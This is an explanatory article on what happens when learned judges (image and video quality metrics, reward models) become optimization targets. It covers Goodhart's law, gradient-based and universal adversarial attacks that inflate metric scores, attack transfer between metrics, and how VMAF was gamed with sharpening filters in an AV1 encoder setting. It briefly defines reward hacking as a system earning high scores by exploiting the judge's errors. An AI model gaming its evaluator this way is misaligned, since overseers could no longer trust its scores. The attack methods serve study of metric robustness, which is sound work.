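# What happens to evaluation when learned judges are also optimization targets

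## What is a learned judge, and when is its score informative?

A learned judge is a model trained on human ratings or preferences to score outputs in place of people. The outputs may be photographs, compressed video, synthetic speech, translations or a chatbot's answers. Engineers use such judges because asking people is slow and expensive, and a system under development may need thousands of scores a day. The judge's score is a proxy, often a good one, for an output's true quality, meaning what careful human raters would say of it. Problems arise when engineers start trying to raise the score as well as read it, because an output can score well for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

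Much of the evidence on this comes from perceptual quality metrics, which are learned or partly learned judges of how good an image, video or sound seems to people.

### From human ratings to a score

Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) built such a metric in *KonIQ-10k*. They took 10,073 photographs from a public collection and gathered 1.2 million quality ratings from 1,459 crowd workers, 120 for each photograph. The average of a photograph's ratings is its mean opinion score (MOS). They then took a neural network that could already recognise objects in pictures and trained it to predict the MOS from the pixels alone. They estimate that the network's score for a new photograph is about as good as the average of nine people's ratings. For video, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a separate standard for collecting ratings, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia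 applications*.

The KonIQ-10k network is a no-reference metric, which means it scores an output without using the original. A full-reference metric measures how far the output departs from the original, which suits compression and restoration. No-reference metrics have more uses but have generally tracked human opinion less closely, though some newer ones beat many full-reference methods, according to *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud et al., 2023), a benchmark of attacks on no-reference metrics.

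Older full-reference metrics are fixed formulas with no learned parts. The best known, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends only on the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Blurring a picture changes most pixels very little, so it lowers PSNR only slightly, yet people notice it at once. Mismatches like this are the reason for learning metrics from human judgments.

### The judges that recur

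*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures the distance between two images as a neural network represents them. LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, records its internal activations at several layers, weights each channel, and adds up the squared differences. The weights are fitted to the choices of people who saw a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and picked the closer one. One variant fits only 1,472 weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Even before this fitting, the networks agreed with people's choices 67 to 69 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for older formulas and 73.9 percent for other people.

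VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) is a full-reference metric for video that Netflix developed with university partners. It computes several simpler measures, including loss of detail and the amount of change between frames, and combines them into one score using a regression model trained on viewers' ratings. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAF as a de facto standard in the video industry for both evaluating and optimizing encoders.

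The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, grades an image generator as a whole and gives no score to any single picture. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They pass a set of real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, another network that classifies photographs, and summarise the features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, as if the features followed a bell curve in many dimensions. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

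$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term compares the average features of the two sets, and the second compares how the features spread and vary together. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same feature mean and covariance. Quite different sets of pictures could meet that condition, so a zero would not prove that the generated images look real. FID is also only partly a learned judge, because its learned part, Inception, was trained on object labels rather than ratings of quality. It belongs here because researchers have used it for years as a stand-in for human opinion.

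For text, the counterpart of a quality metric is a reward model. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the model learns to score each answer so that the difference in scores predicts their choice. In the usual form, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Developers build reward models for images in the same way. A language-model judge, by contrast, is a general-purpose language model that receives an answer with grading instructions and returns a score. Often nobody has fitted it to ratings for the task, so anything it has learned about human preferences comes from its general training.

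### Rank correlation, and the set it belongs to

To validate a judge, researchers gather human ratings for outputs that played no part in fitting it and check whether the judge puts them in the same order. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ outputs once by human rating and once by the judge's score, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of output $i$. If there are no ties,

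$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. A full validation also covers accuracy and consistency, as the video-software company Fora Soft explains in a guide to the ITU's standard for this work, but the order is what matters for picking winners.

Suppose a metric ranks five images just as people do, except that it swaps the best two. Its rank correlation with human rankings is 0.9, which most engineers would accept. The metric is excellent for throwing out bad images, but its correlation on the best two images alone is −1, and anyone who uses it to pick the single best image gets the wrong one. A correlation describes a metric's performance on the outputs used to measure it, and it can change a good deal on other outputs or even on a subset of the same ones.

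This happens with real metrics too. The network of Hosu and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.921 on held-back photographs from its own collection and 0.825 on a separate database. The drop is mild, as one might expect, because both collections consist of ordinary photographs with ordinary faults. Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) tested a harder change in *PIPAL*, gathering 1.13 million human judgments on 29,000 distorted images. These included the outputs of super-resolution programs, which enlarge a small image and fill in the missing detail. Some of these programs, called "PSNR-oriented", had learned to keep pixel error low. Others were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. GANs tend to invent texture that looks plausible but is wrong. The table gives the rank correlation with human opinion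 for LPIPS, PSNR, and three metrics not yet mentioned: PieAPP (learned, full-reference), IFC (a full-reference formula) and the Perceptual Index (no-reference).

| Metric | PSNR-oriented outputs | GAN outputs |
|---|---|---|
| IFC | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Perceptual Index | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |

All 23 metrics that Gu and colleagues tested did worse on the GAN outputs, and their ranking changed. Someone who chose a judge by its record on PSNR-oriented outputs would have picked IFC, which ranked first there but seventeenth on GAN outputs. If the GAN outputs differed less in quality among themselves, that alone would lower every correlation. Gu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the metrics' low tolerance for slightly misplaced details. The result shows that a new kind of output can be enough to lower the metrics'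 correlations and change their ranking, but it doesn't prove that anyone exploited a metric, since most of the programs that produced these outputs were not built to raise the scores in the table.

Fitting a judge more closely to its data does not necessarily help with this. When Zhang and colleagues used the human choices to adjust every weight in the network, instead of only the channel weights, agreement with people improved on the kinds of distortion in the training data but got worse on the outputs of real image-processing programs.

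It therefore makes sense to call a judge informative only about particular outputs or systems, when its scores still rank them as human raters would. Optimization changes which outputs the judge has to score. The outputs in a validation set usually vary for many reasons, while an optimized system produces its outputs because the judge gave high scores to them or to similar ones.

### How a judge becomes a target

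The mildest way to optimize against a learned judge is to choose settings by its score. Heusel and colleagues tuned the learning rates of their image generators by watching whether FID was falling, stopped training when it no longer fell, and then reported FID as the result. This is ordinary practice, and a few such choices can exploit a metric only to a limited extent, but many choices add up. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) remark in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that the whole field has in effect been minimizing FID for nearly a decade, as researchers keep the designs that lower it. A single choice can also carry a judge's error into a product. Netflix uses VMAF to decide which resolution to send at a given data rate, and Bampis and colleagues report that the older version tended to favour a higher resolution at low data rates, with compression artifacts that could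 annoy viewers.

Developers can also use a judge to filter data, keeping only the training examples that score above some threshold. A generator trained on the remaining examples will tend to reproduce whatever the judge overrates, even though the judge never scores its outputs. Best-of-n selection uses the judge after training. The system generates n outputs and shows the user the one the judge scores highest. This does not change the system, but the optimization pressure on the judge's score grows with n.

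Gradient descent through the judge is more direct. Most learned judges are neural networks, so engineers can compute how to change each pixel of an image, or each weight of the system that made it, to improve the score. They commonly train image-restoration networks on LPIPS this way. FID long seemed impractical to optimize like this, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, more than a training step can handle. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping running statistics over a large pool of recent images while sending gradients only through the current batch of about a thousand. One of their generators reached an FID of 0.72.

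Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the judge. The system produces outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. It therefore works with text, which can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can, and with judges whose internals the developers cannot see. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained system earns its high scores by exploiting the judge's errors. Optimization pressure is the general term for how hard anyone has selected, tuned or trained outputs to score well, and it covers all five routes.

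### Inflation, reversal and saturation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard reference for what happens next. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a past statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

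Strathern's sentence is probably too strong for learned judges. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reserves the term overoptimization for cases where people optimize a metric so hard that further optimization is useless or harmful. Before that point, raising a judge's score may also raise quality, and how long this lasts has to be measured.

Inflation means that the score rises by more than true quality does. Pupils who drill on past exam papers may gain twenty marks but know only slightly more mathematics. A small amount of inflation is almost unavoidable, even without hacking. We can treat a score as true quality plus an error. Picking the highest scorer out of many favours good outputs, but it also favours errors that happen to raise the score. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of the winner's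 lead over the average score is error. The winner is still better on average than a random pick, but by less than the difference in their scores.

In a reversal, the score rises while true quality falls. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for each call they finish and they start cutting callers off, the number of finished calls will rise while fewer callers get help.

A score can also saturate, meaning that it reaches the level of real data while people can still see faults. A spelling checker may flag no more errors in a student's essay than in a published article, even though a reader finds the essay muddled. FID has reached this point on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet's validation photographs with its training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, so by this measure their pictures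 are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. Yet their pictures remain clearly distinguishable from real ones.

A rising score can accompany inflation, reversal or real improvement. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the training judge, which is the judge whose score the system was optimized to raise. The most direct evidence is a human audit, in which people give new ratings to a sample of the optimized system's outputs. A cheaper option is a held-out judge, which the developers use only for evaluation, never for training, tuning or selection. How informative the held-out judge is depends largely on how independent it is of the training judge. A related judge, one that shares data, architecture, labels or a teacher model with the training judge, may share its errors, in which case both scores can rise while the outputs get no better.

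## How can an image's score rise when the image has not improved?

A 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph consists of 268,203 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. People don't notice small changes to most of these numbers, but a neural network metric uses them all. Someone who knows how each number affects the score can therefore slightly change thousands of them and raise the score a lot without making the picture look better. Researchers call this an adversarial attack on the metric, and they adopted the techniques from earlier work on fooling image classifiers.

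### Following the gradient

Let $x$ stand for the image's pixel values and $f(x)$ for its score. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the score rises as that value goes up. The software that trains neural networks computes gradients anyway, so getting this one takes little more work than scoring the image. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

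Suppose no pixel value may move by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest if every value with a positive derivative goes up by $\varepsilon$ and every value with a negative one goes down by $\varepsilon$. This is the one-step attack, or fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

A hypothetical example shows why this works so well. Suppose that changing one pixel value by one step on the 0–255 brightness scale changes a 100-point score by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Changing all 268,203 values by ten steps, each in the direction that raises the score, then adds about 27 points. If the directions are random, the increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the score typically changes by about a twentieth of a point. A metric can therefore be very stable under ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to small changes chosen to raise its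 score.

The approximation holds only close to the original image, because the gradient changes as the pixels move. The iterated attack takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\}.$$

The clipping keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. A common variant adds a share of the earlier gradients to each new one to stop the path from zigzagging.

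Both attacks need a new gradient for every image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern $p$ that raises the score of most images $x$ when added to them, so that $f(x+p) > f(x)$. Antsiferova and colleagues made such patterns in three ways. They averaged the one-step changes for a large set of training images, trained the pattern's pixel values to raise the score over many batches of images, and trained a second network to generate a pattern from random noise. Once the pattern is made, anyone can add it to an image without access to the metric.

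### Raising one metric while holding another still

A limit on each pixel is a crude way to keep an image from changing. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed a subtler constraint in 2008, in a method they named maximum differentiation competition. Its purpose was to compare two metrics, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Starting from an image $x_0$, the method looks for two images that $f_2$ scores alike and $f_1$ scores as differently as possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, a different team from the makers of LPIPS, write the problem as

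$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{x,y} \; f_1(x) - f_1(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_2(x) = f_2(y) = f_2(x_0).$$

The two metrics cannot both be right about this pair, so people decide between them by looking at the images. If one image is plainly better, $f_2$ fails to detect the difference, but if they look equally good, the gap between their $f_1$ scores does not reflect a difference in quality.

To find such images one has to raise $f_1$ without disturbing $f_2$. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients. A step along $g_1$ would usually change both scores, so the method first removes the part of $g_1$ that lies along $g_2$:

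$$p = g_1 - \frac{g_2^{T} g_1}{g_2^{T} g_2}\, g_2.$$

Multiplying both sides by $g_2^{T}$ gives $g_2^{T} p = 0$, so a small step along $p$ leaves $f_2$ unchanged. It still raises $f_1$, unless the two gradients are parallel, which makes $p = 0$. For a two-pixel image with $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and $g_2 = (1, 1)$, the formula gives $p = (1, -1)$, which brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. The second metric's gains and losses cancel, while the first metric's score rises by $3 - 1 = 2$ for each unit of change. With real metrics, a step of any size makes $f_2$ drift a little, so the procedure follows each step with small corrections along $g_2$.

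Antsiferova and colleagues used one half of this method as an attack. They raised the score on the metric under test while holding the mean squared error from the original image fixed. An engineer who checked only the squared error could not tell that the score had changed.

### The first broad benchmark

Earlier studies had attacked a few metrics at a time. Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine attacks against 15 no-reference metrics, 13 for images and two for video. They used the one-step method, three iterated versions of it, the three universal patterns, maximum differentiation, and a method by Korhonen and You that concentrates the changes in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them. Most of the attacks could change a pixel by at most ten brightness levels out of 255. The team learned the universal patterns on three collections of images and tested all the attacks on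 three others. They designed every attack to raise scores, because that is how people cheat in practice.

To compare metrics with different scales, the team mapped their scores onto a common scale, on which the unattacked images ran from 0 to 1. A metric's gain is the average rise over $n$ images:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f(x'_i) - f(x_i) \right).$$

An attacked image can score above 1. Mean gains ranged from 0.104 for the metric MANIQA to 2.591 for FPR, which tries to infer from a distorted picture how a network would have represented the undistorted original. The average attacked image therefore scored far higher under FPR than the best untouched image in the test. KonCept512, the network that Hosu and colleagues trained on KonIQ-10k, had the median gain of the 15 metrics, 0.328, which is enough to lift an image from the midpoint of the scale to about 0.83.

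The next table gives the mean gain for six of the metrics. Its last four columns give the effect of four individual attacks as energy distances, which measure how far the whole distribution of scores moved. A negative value means the scores went down.

| Metric | Mean gain, all attacks | Trained universal pattern | One step | Iterated | Squared error held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | −0.390 | 0.499 | 1.403 | 0.698 |
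| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.295 | 0.285 | 1.063 | 0.383 |
| HyperIQA | 0.232 | 0.072 | −0.406 | 1.366 | 0.848 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| KonCept512 | 0.328 | 0.419 | 0.574 | 1.248 | 0.753 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 1.705 | 0.682 | 3.344 | 1.703 |

Iterated attacks were the strongest against every metric. With HyperIQA, for example, one large step along the metric's gradient lowered the scores, but ten small steps within the same limit raised them a great deal, so testing only the one-step attack would have made HyperIQA look safe.

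MANIQA's first place also calls for caution. Its mean gain is the lowest partly because the universal patterns lowered its scores instead of raising them. Against the plain iterated attack, it ranked only twelfth of the 15, while CLIP-IQA, sixth by mean gain, resisted best. The average depends on which attacks it includes, and a developer who trains a system by gradient descent should probably care most about the iterated attack.

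Antsiferova and colleagues found that the more robust metrics commonly crop or resize the image before scoring it. MANIQA looks at a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, and RankIQA shrinks the image to that size. Shrinking plausibly helps because it averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the fine pattern an attack relies on. But SPAQ also crops and was less robust, with a mean gain of 0.671, while META-IQA does neither and was among the more robust. Because the fifteen metrics differ in many other ways, comparing them can't establish which feature makes a metric robust.

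A larger gap is that nobody asked people to look at the attacked images. The team instead estimated visible damage with PSNR, squared error and SSIM (structural similarity), an older formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. They chose these because simple formulas that use the original are harder to fool. The benchmark therefore shows that scores rose after bounded pixel changes, but not whether the pictures looked better. They probably didn't, except where viewers happened to like a slight gain in contrast or sharpness.

 

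Many of the images in the benchmark probably got worse as their scores rose. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph after an attack on the metric BRISQUE, and the added noise is plain to see even though the attack had a limit of eight levels, two fewer than the benchmark usually allowed.

The benchmark has grown since the paper. Moscow State University runs it as a public leaderboard (MSU, 2023), which now covers more than 40 metrics, including full-reference ones, with the same nine attacks and six datasets. The MSU page that describes the participants still lists the original 15. The leaderboard's news list shows no new metrics or attacks since September 2024, when 23 metrics were added.

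### Letting people check the pictures

Zhang and colleagues did ask people to look. They attacked four no-reference metrics of different kinds: BRISQUE, which engineers designed by hand around the statistics of natural photographs; CORNIA, which compares patches of an image with a learned codebook; and two deep networks, Ma19 and UNIQUE. For each starting image $x_0$ they searched for an image $x$ that maximizes

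$$-D(x, x_0) + \lambda \left( f(x) - q_0 \right)^2,$$

where $D$ is a full-reference measure of the difference between the two images, $q_0$ is the human rating of $x_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how much visible change to accept for a bigger error. The squared term rewards an error in either direction. Poor images were easier to push up, and good ones easier to push down.

No formula reliably predicts which changes people can see, so the team generated 32 versions of each image with different values of $\lambda$ and showed them to fifteen people in a controlled viewing room. The viewers saw the original and the altered image for one second each and said whether they looked different. A version passed if viewers saw no difference 75 percent of the time. For each image, the team kept the passing version whose score changed the most.

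They did this for 12 images, four metrics and four choices of $D$, which gave 192 counterexamples. Then they ranked the 12 originals together with their 12 near-identical copies. Before the attacks, all four metrics had rank correlations of at least 0.9 with human ratings. With the copies included, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. Twelve images is a small sample, and the method assumes that a picture people can't tell from the original deserves the same rating, which seems hard to dispute. This result answers the section's question more directly than the larger benchmark does, because the scores changed while the quality stayed the same.

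### Metrics that can see the original

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether having the original image to compare with protects a full-reference metric from attack. They used human choices between two distorted patches, the kind of data that LPIPS learned from, and kept 12,227 cases where all five people had made the same choice. In each case, they altered the patch that the metric rated closer to the original until the metric rated the other patch closer or the attack ran out of steps. No pixel value could move by more than about four brightness levels.

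When a metric initially agreed with people, the iterated attack reversed its choice in 78 percent of cases for one version of LPIPS, 88 percent for another, 54 percent for SSIM, and 24 percent for plain squared error. DISTS, a learned metric that tolerates differences in fine texture, had the lowest rate at 21 percent, so learning from human choices does not by itself make a metric fragile. Changing a single pixel reversed the first LPIPS version's choice in 82 percent of cases, but the patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, and one pixel matters less in a full-size photograph.

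Most of these attacks worsened the better image's score, which no developer would want to do. Ghildyal and Liu also tested the case relevant to optimization, altering the worse image until LPIPS scored it as the better one, and succeeded 60 percent of the time. They judged the alterations invisible from their own inspection and the size of the pixel changes, without a panel of viewers.

### Do attacks carry over to other metrics?

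If metrics didn't share errors, we could detect an attack on one by checking a second. The evidence is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues tested each metric on the counterexamples they had made for the other three, its rank correlation with human ratings mostly stayed above 0.85 and never fell below 0.61.

Ghildyal and Liu found that attacks carried over more often among full-reference metrics. They attacked one version of LPIPS by shifting pixels slightly, kept 2,726 successful attacks in which they could see no change, and added 20 steps of the iterated attack. The resulting images reversed 43 percent of the correct choices made by another version of LPIPS, 33 percent for DISTS, 26 percent for SSIM and 12 percent for squared error. On a second dataset, with strong human preferences and larger images, the iterated attack alone carried over in fewer than 10 percent of cases for nearly every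 metric. The scores still moved in the wrong direction, but seldom far enough to reverse a choice.

An attacker can also aim for carry-over from the start. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, attack a no-reference metric whose internals they cannot see by using several others that they can. Their idea is that a metric's gradient contains a lot of local noise peculiar to that metric, and that averaging removes it. They add random noise to the image $m$ times, compute the gradient of each of $K$ known metrics at each noisy copy, and take the mean:

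$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{Km}\sum_{k,\,i} \nabla f_k(x + \sigma z_{k,i}).$$

The sum runs over every known metric $k$ and every noisy copy $i$. Here $z_{k,i}$ is standard random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The attack takes one step along the sign of $\hat{g}$, leaving out pixels where the gradient is tiny or where a model of human vision predicts the change would be visible.

In one test, Liu and colleagues attacked a metric called DBCNN and measured the rank correlation between its scores before and after the attack, so a lower value means more disruption. The correlation was 0.84 with a single known metric and no smoothing, 0.79 with three known metrics, 0.67 with one smoothed metric, and 0.57 with three smoothed metrics. Smoothing helped more than adding metrics, which suggests that the metrics differ mainly in the fine detail of their gradients and are more alike once that detail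 is removed.

However, the metrics may share an accurate measure of quality. SEGA lowers the score of any image that starts above 50 out of 100 and raises the rest. If its changes are visible, a good photograph should score lower. Liu and colleagues checked visibility with SSIM and similar formulas, but SSIM values of about 0.84 to 0.88 do not rule out visible damage. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the disruption to the scores was error. SEGA shows that attacks on no-reference metrics carry over better than the 2022 results suggested, but it doesn't overturn the finding that changes people cannot see carry over poorly.

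An attacker who can query the target metric for scores needs no other metric. Liu and colleagues compared SEGA with a method by Ran and colleagues that searches at random and keeps what works. Ran's method changed DBCNN's scores by 41 points on average, against about 10 for SEGA. Such searches can take nearly 10,000 queries for one image, which is a lot for a casual attacker but very few for a training run.

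### Does ordinary training find these directions?

An attack proves that small changes to an ordinary image can raise its score without improving its quality, but not that training will produce such changes. A sceptic can still doubt that attacks matter, because engineers who train an image-restoration network don't adjust each pixel of each picture to deceive a metric.

Among optimization methods, this objection applies most strongly to best-of-n selection. In the invented example above, random pixel noise moved the score by a twentieth of a point and the attack moved it by 27, so no feasible number of random draws would find the attack. Selection can still exploit a metric's errors, but only errors about differences that appear among the generator's outputs, such as oversharpening or a particular colour.

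Training by gradient descent is closer to an attack, because it uses the same gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and let the matrix $J$ record how each pixel responds to each of the generator's weights. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta J^{T} g$, which changes the image by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx \eta \, J J^{T} g.$$

So training follows the attack's gradient multiplied by $JJ^{T}$, which keeps the changes that the generator can easily make and suppresses the rest. Because all images share the same weights, changes that raise the score for most images add up over a batch, while those that work for only one tend to cancel out. Universal perturbations are built by a similar kind of averaging, so they are better evidence about training than the stronger attacks on single images. These perturbations had less effect than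 the single-image attacks on most metrics, but still had a large effect on some.

Other terms in the training objective, such as a penalty for straying from the original, can also hold the generator back. Zhang and colleagues point out that image restoration guided by a metric differs from their attack in degree. A restoration program that uses a no-reference metric to judge what looks natural maximizes closeness to the given image plus $\lambda$ times the metric's score, and their attack has much the same form with a different $\lambda$. When they dropped the closeness term and maximized each of the four metrics alone, as if to enhance a picture, all four produced images with higher scores and annoying, clearly visible distortions. They were still adjusting pixels directly, so this case falls between an attack and training a generator.

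Some reports also come from ordinary development. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, a benchmark of defences, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) note that people may attack metrics "intentionally or not". They cite super-resolution programs that produced visual artifacts after their developers added a quality metric to the training objective. Antsiferova and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimizing for LPIPS made images brighter. A shift in brightness is much coarser than the faint pixel patterns of an attack, and much easier for a generator to learn.

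## What happened when video encoders were tuned to raise VMAF?

A video encoder compresses video into as few bits as possible, and encoder makers compete on picture quality at a given data rate. Many of them judge their progress by VMAF. Netflix's *VMAF* page says that the Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind the AV1 video format, names Netflix's software as the standard tool for computing metrics in its encoder comparisons. The sharpening and contrast filters in an ordinary photo editor were enough to raise VMAF, and they are much cruder than the pixel patterns of an adversarial attack.

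### Why contrast raises the score

VMAF v0, the generation of models that Netflix replaced in June 2026, feeds six numbers about each frame into its regression model. One measures motion, four measure visual information fidelity (VIF) at scales from fine to coarse, and one comes from the detail loss metric (DLM). In the memo *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), Zhi Li, one of VMAF's developers at Netflix, explains how contrast affects them.

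VIF treats each small region of the test picture as a copy of the original region, multiplied by a gain $g$, plus some noise. Blurring and compression usually give a gain below 1, because they flatten detail. VIF then estimates how much information about the original reaches the viewer's eye and divides it by the amount the original itself would deliver:

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{g_i^2 S_i}{\sigma_{V,i}^2 + \sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{S_i}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}.$$

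Here $S_i$ is the strength of the original's detail in region $i$, $\sigma_{V,i}^2$ is the noise that the distortion added, and $\sigma_N^2$ is a fixed amount of noise representing the limits of human vision. VIF is exactly 1 for two identical pictures. If $S$ is three times $\sigma_N^2$ in a single region, the original delivers $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. Without added noise, halving the contrast reduces this to 0.81 bits, for a VIF of 0.40. Raising the contrast by half delivers 2.95 bits, more than the original does, for a VIF of 1.48.

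DLM breaks both pictures down into horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at several scales. For each piece of detail, with strength $O$ in the original and $T$ in the test picture, it works out how much of the original survives, $R$, and this normally can't exceed $O$. The designers of DLM made an exception for contrast enhancement:

$$R = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } |\psi_O - \psi_T| < 1^\circ, \\ \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(T/O)\cdot O & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

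The angle $\psi$ expresses the ratio of vertical to horizontal detail at one spot. Multiplying the whole picture by 1.5 scales both kinds of detail by the same factor, so the angle stays the same and DLM credits the full, larger value. Li points out that sharpening and similar filters behave like local contrast changes, so they trigger the same rule.

VMAF rewards enhancement by design. People often prefer a picture with a little more contrast, and Li considers it a strength of VMAF over PSNR and SSIM that it can register such improvements. But people prefer more contrast only up to a point. Netflix designed VMAF for compressed and rescaled video, where VIF and DLM normally stay at or below 1 and more surviving detail means a better picture. The regression model presumably continues that trend above 1, where it had few ratings, if any, from which to learn when contrast becomes too much. Li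 thinks VMAF scores are too high when enhancement is overdone.

### From a contrast filter to an encoder setting

Researchers at Moscow State University came across the problem because they publish a yearly comparison of encoders and their readers kept asking them to use VMAF. Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, tried two standard filters on four high-definition clips. Unsharp masking, which sharpens despite its name, subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds a share $a$ of the difference back:

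$$x' = x + a\,(x - \mathrm{blur}(x)).$$

Histogram equalization spreads an image's brightness values more evenly over the available range. The team used a program to search for filter settings that raised VMAF and left SSIM nearly unchanged, then compressed the filtered clips at 3 megabits per second with x264, a widely used encoder.

On a time-lapse film of a bay, equalization raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The effect varied by clip. Unsharp masking had no effect on a crowd scene but worked well on clips of a kayak and a boxer's speed bag. Zvezdakova and colleagues thought the frames looked about the same before and after, but they did not check this with viewers. They also argued that any alteration should lower a full-reference metric's score. That holds for a metric that measures closeness to the original, but it does not obviously hold for one that predicts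 what people will like.

A year later, Google added the filter to libaom, the Alliance for Open Media's open-source AV1 encoder, as part of a setting called tune=vmaf. The encoder's source code contains an unsharp-masking function and the constant 97.42773, which matches, to four decimals, the VMAF score Li got for a frame compared with itself.

Deng, Han and Xu, who developed the setting, tried two ways of raising VMAF. One was rate-distortion optimization, in which the encoder weighs the bits each coding choice uses against the distortion it causes, as measured here by VMAF. The other was to process the picture before encoding it. At equal VMAF, rate-distortion optimization cut the bitrate by 4.69 percent and preprocessing cut it by 37.91 percent, according to results cited in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021).

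Rate-distortion optimization changes how an encoder allocates bits within a given picture, while preprocessing changes the picture before the encoder compresses it. The eightfold difference suggests that most of the VMAF gain available to developers came from outside compression. A 38 percent reduction in bitrate would be a huge advance if the two videos looked equally good, but equal VMAF scores can't establish that when a sharpening filter has raised one of them.

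### Netflix caps the gain

In the memo, published in July 2020, Li praised Google's work and accepted that enhancement can please viewers, but argued that people who compare encoders often want to assess compression alone. They can't just ask for encodes without preprocessing, because outsiders can't separate preprocessing from compression in a proprietary encoder. Netflix therefore added a version of VMAF called "no enhancement gain", or NEG.

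In VIF, NEG replaces each local gain $g_i$ with $\min(g_i, 1)$. In DLM, it keeps the contrast rule but limits the credited detail so that $|R| \le |O|$. Making detail stronger than it was in the original then no longer raises either feature's score. Li left both limits adjustable, so users can allow some enhancement.

The memo gives scores for the first frame of a small test clip. VMAF normally caps scores at 100, but Li turned the cap off to show the full effect.

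| Frame | DLM | VMAF | DLM with cap | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 97.4 | 1.000 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 1.069 | 112.0 | 0.953 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalized | 1.168 | 144.0 | 0.938 | 78.7 |
| Encoded with libaom | 0.993 | 95.1 | 0.987 | 93.4 |
| Encoded with libaom, tune=vmaf | 1.038 | 104.8 | 0.965 | 87.7 |

The tuned encode scores almost ten points higher than the ordinary one under standard VMAF, and higher than the uncompressed original, but under NEG it scores nearly six points lower than the ordinary encode. For the sharpened frame, VIF stayed below 1 at all four scales, so the rise in VMAF almost certainly came from DLM and its contrast exception. Equalization raised both VIF and DLM.

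The table covers one frame from one 352 by 288 pixel clip, and nobody rated the frame. It shows how the formulas respond to the alterations, but not which encode a viewer would choose. NEG scores the sharpened and equalized frames 12 and 19 points lower than the original, so it penalizes these enhancements rather than just ignoring them.

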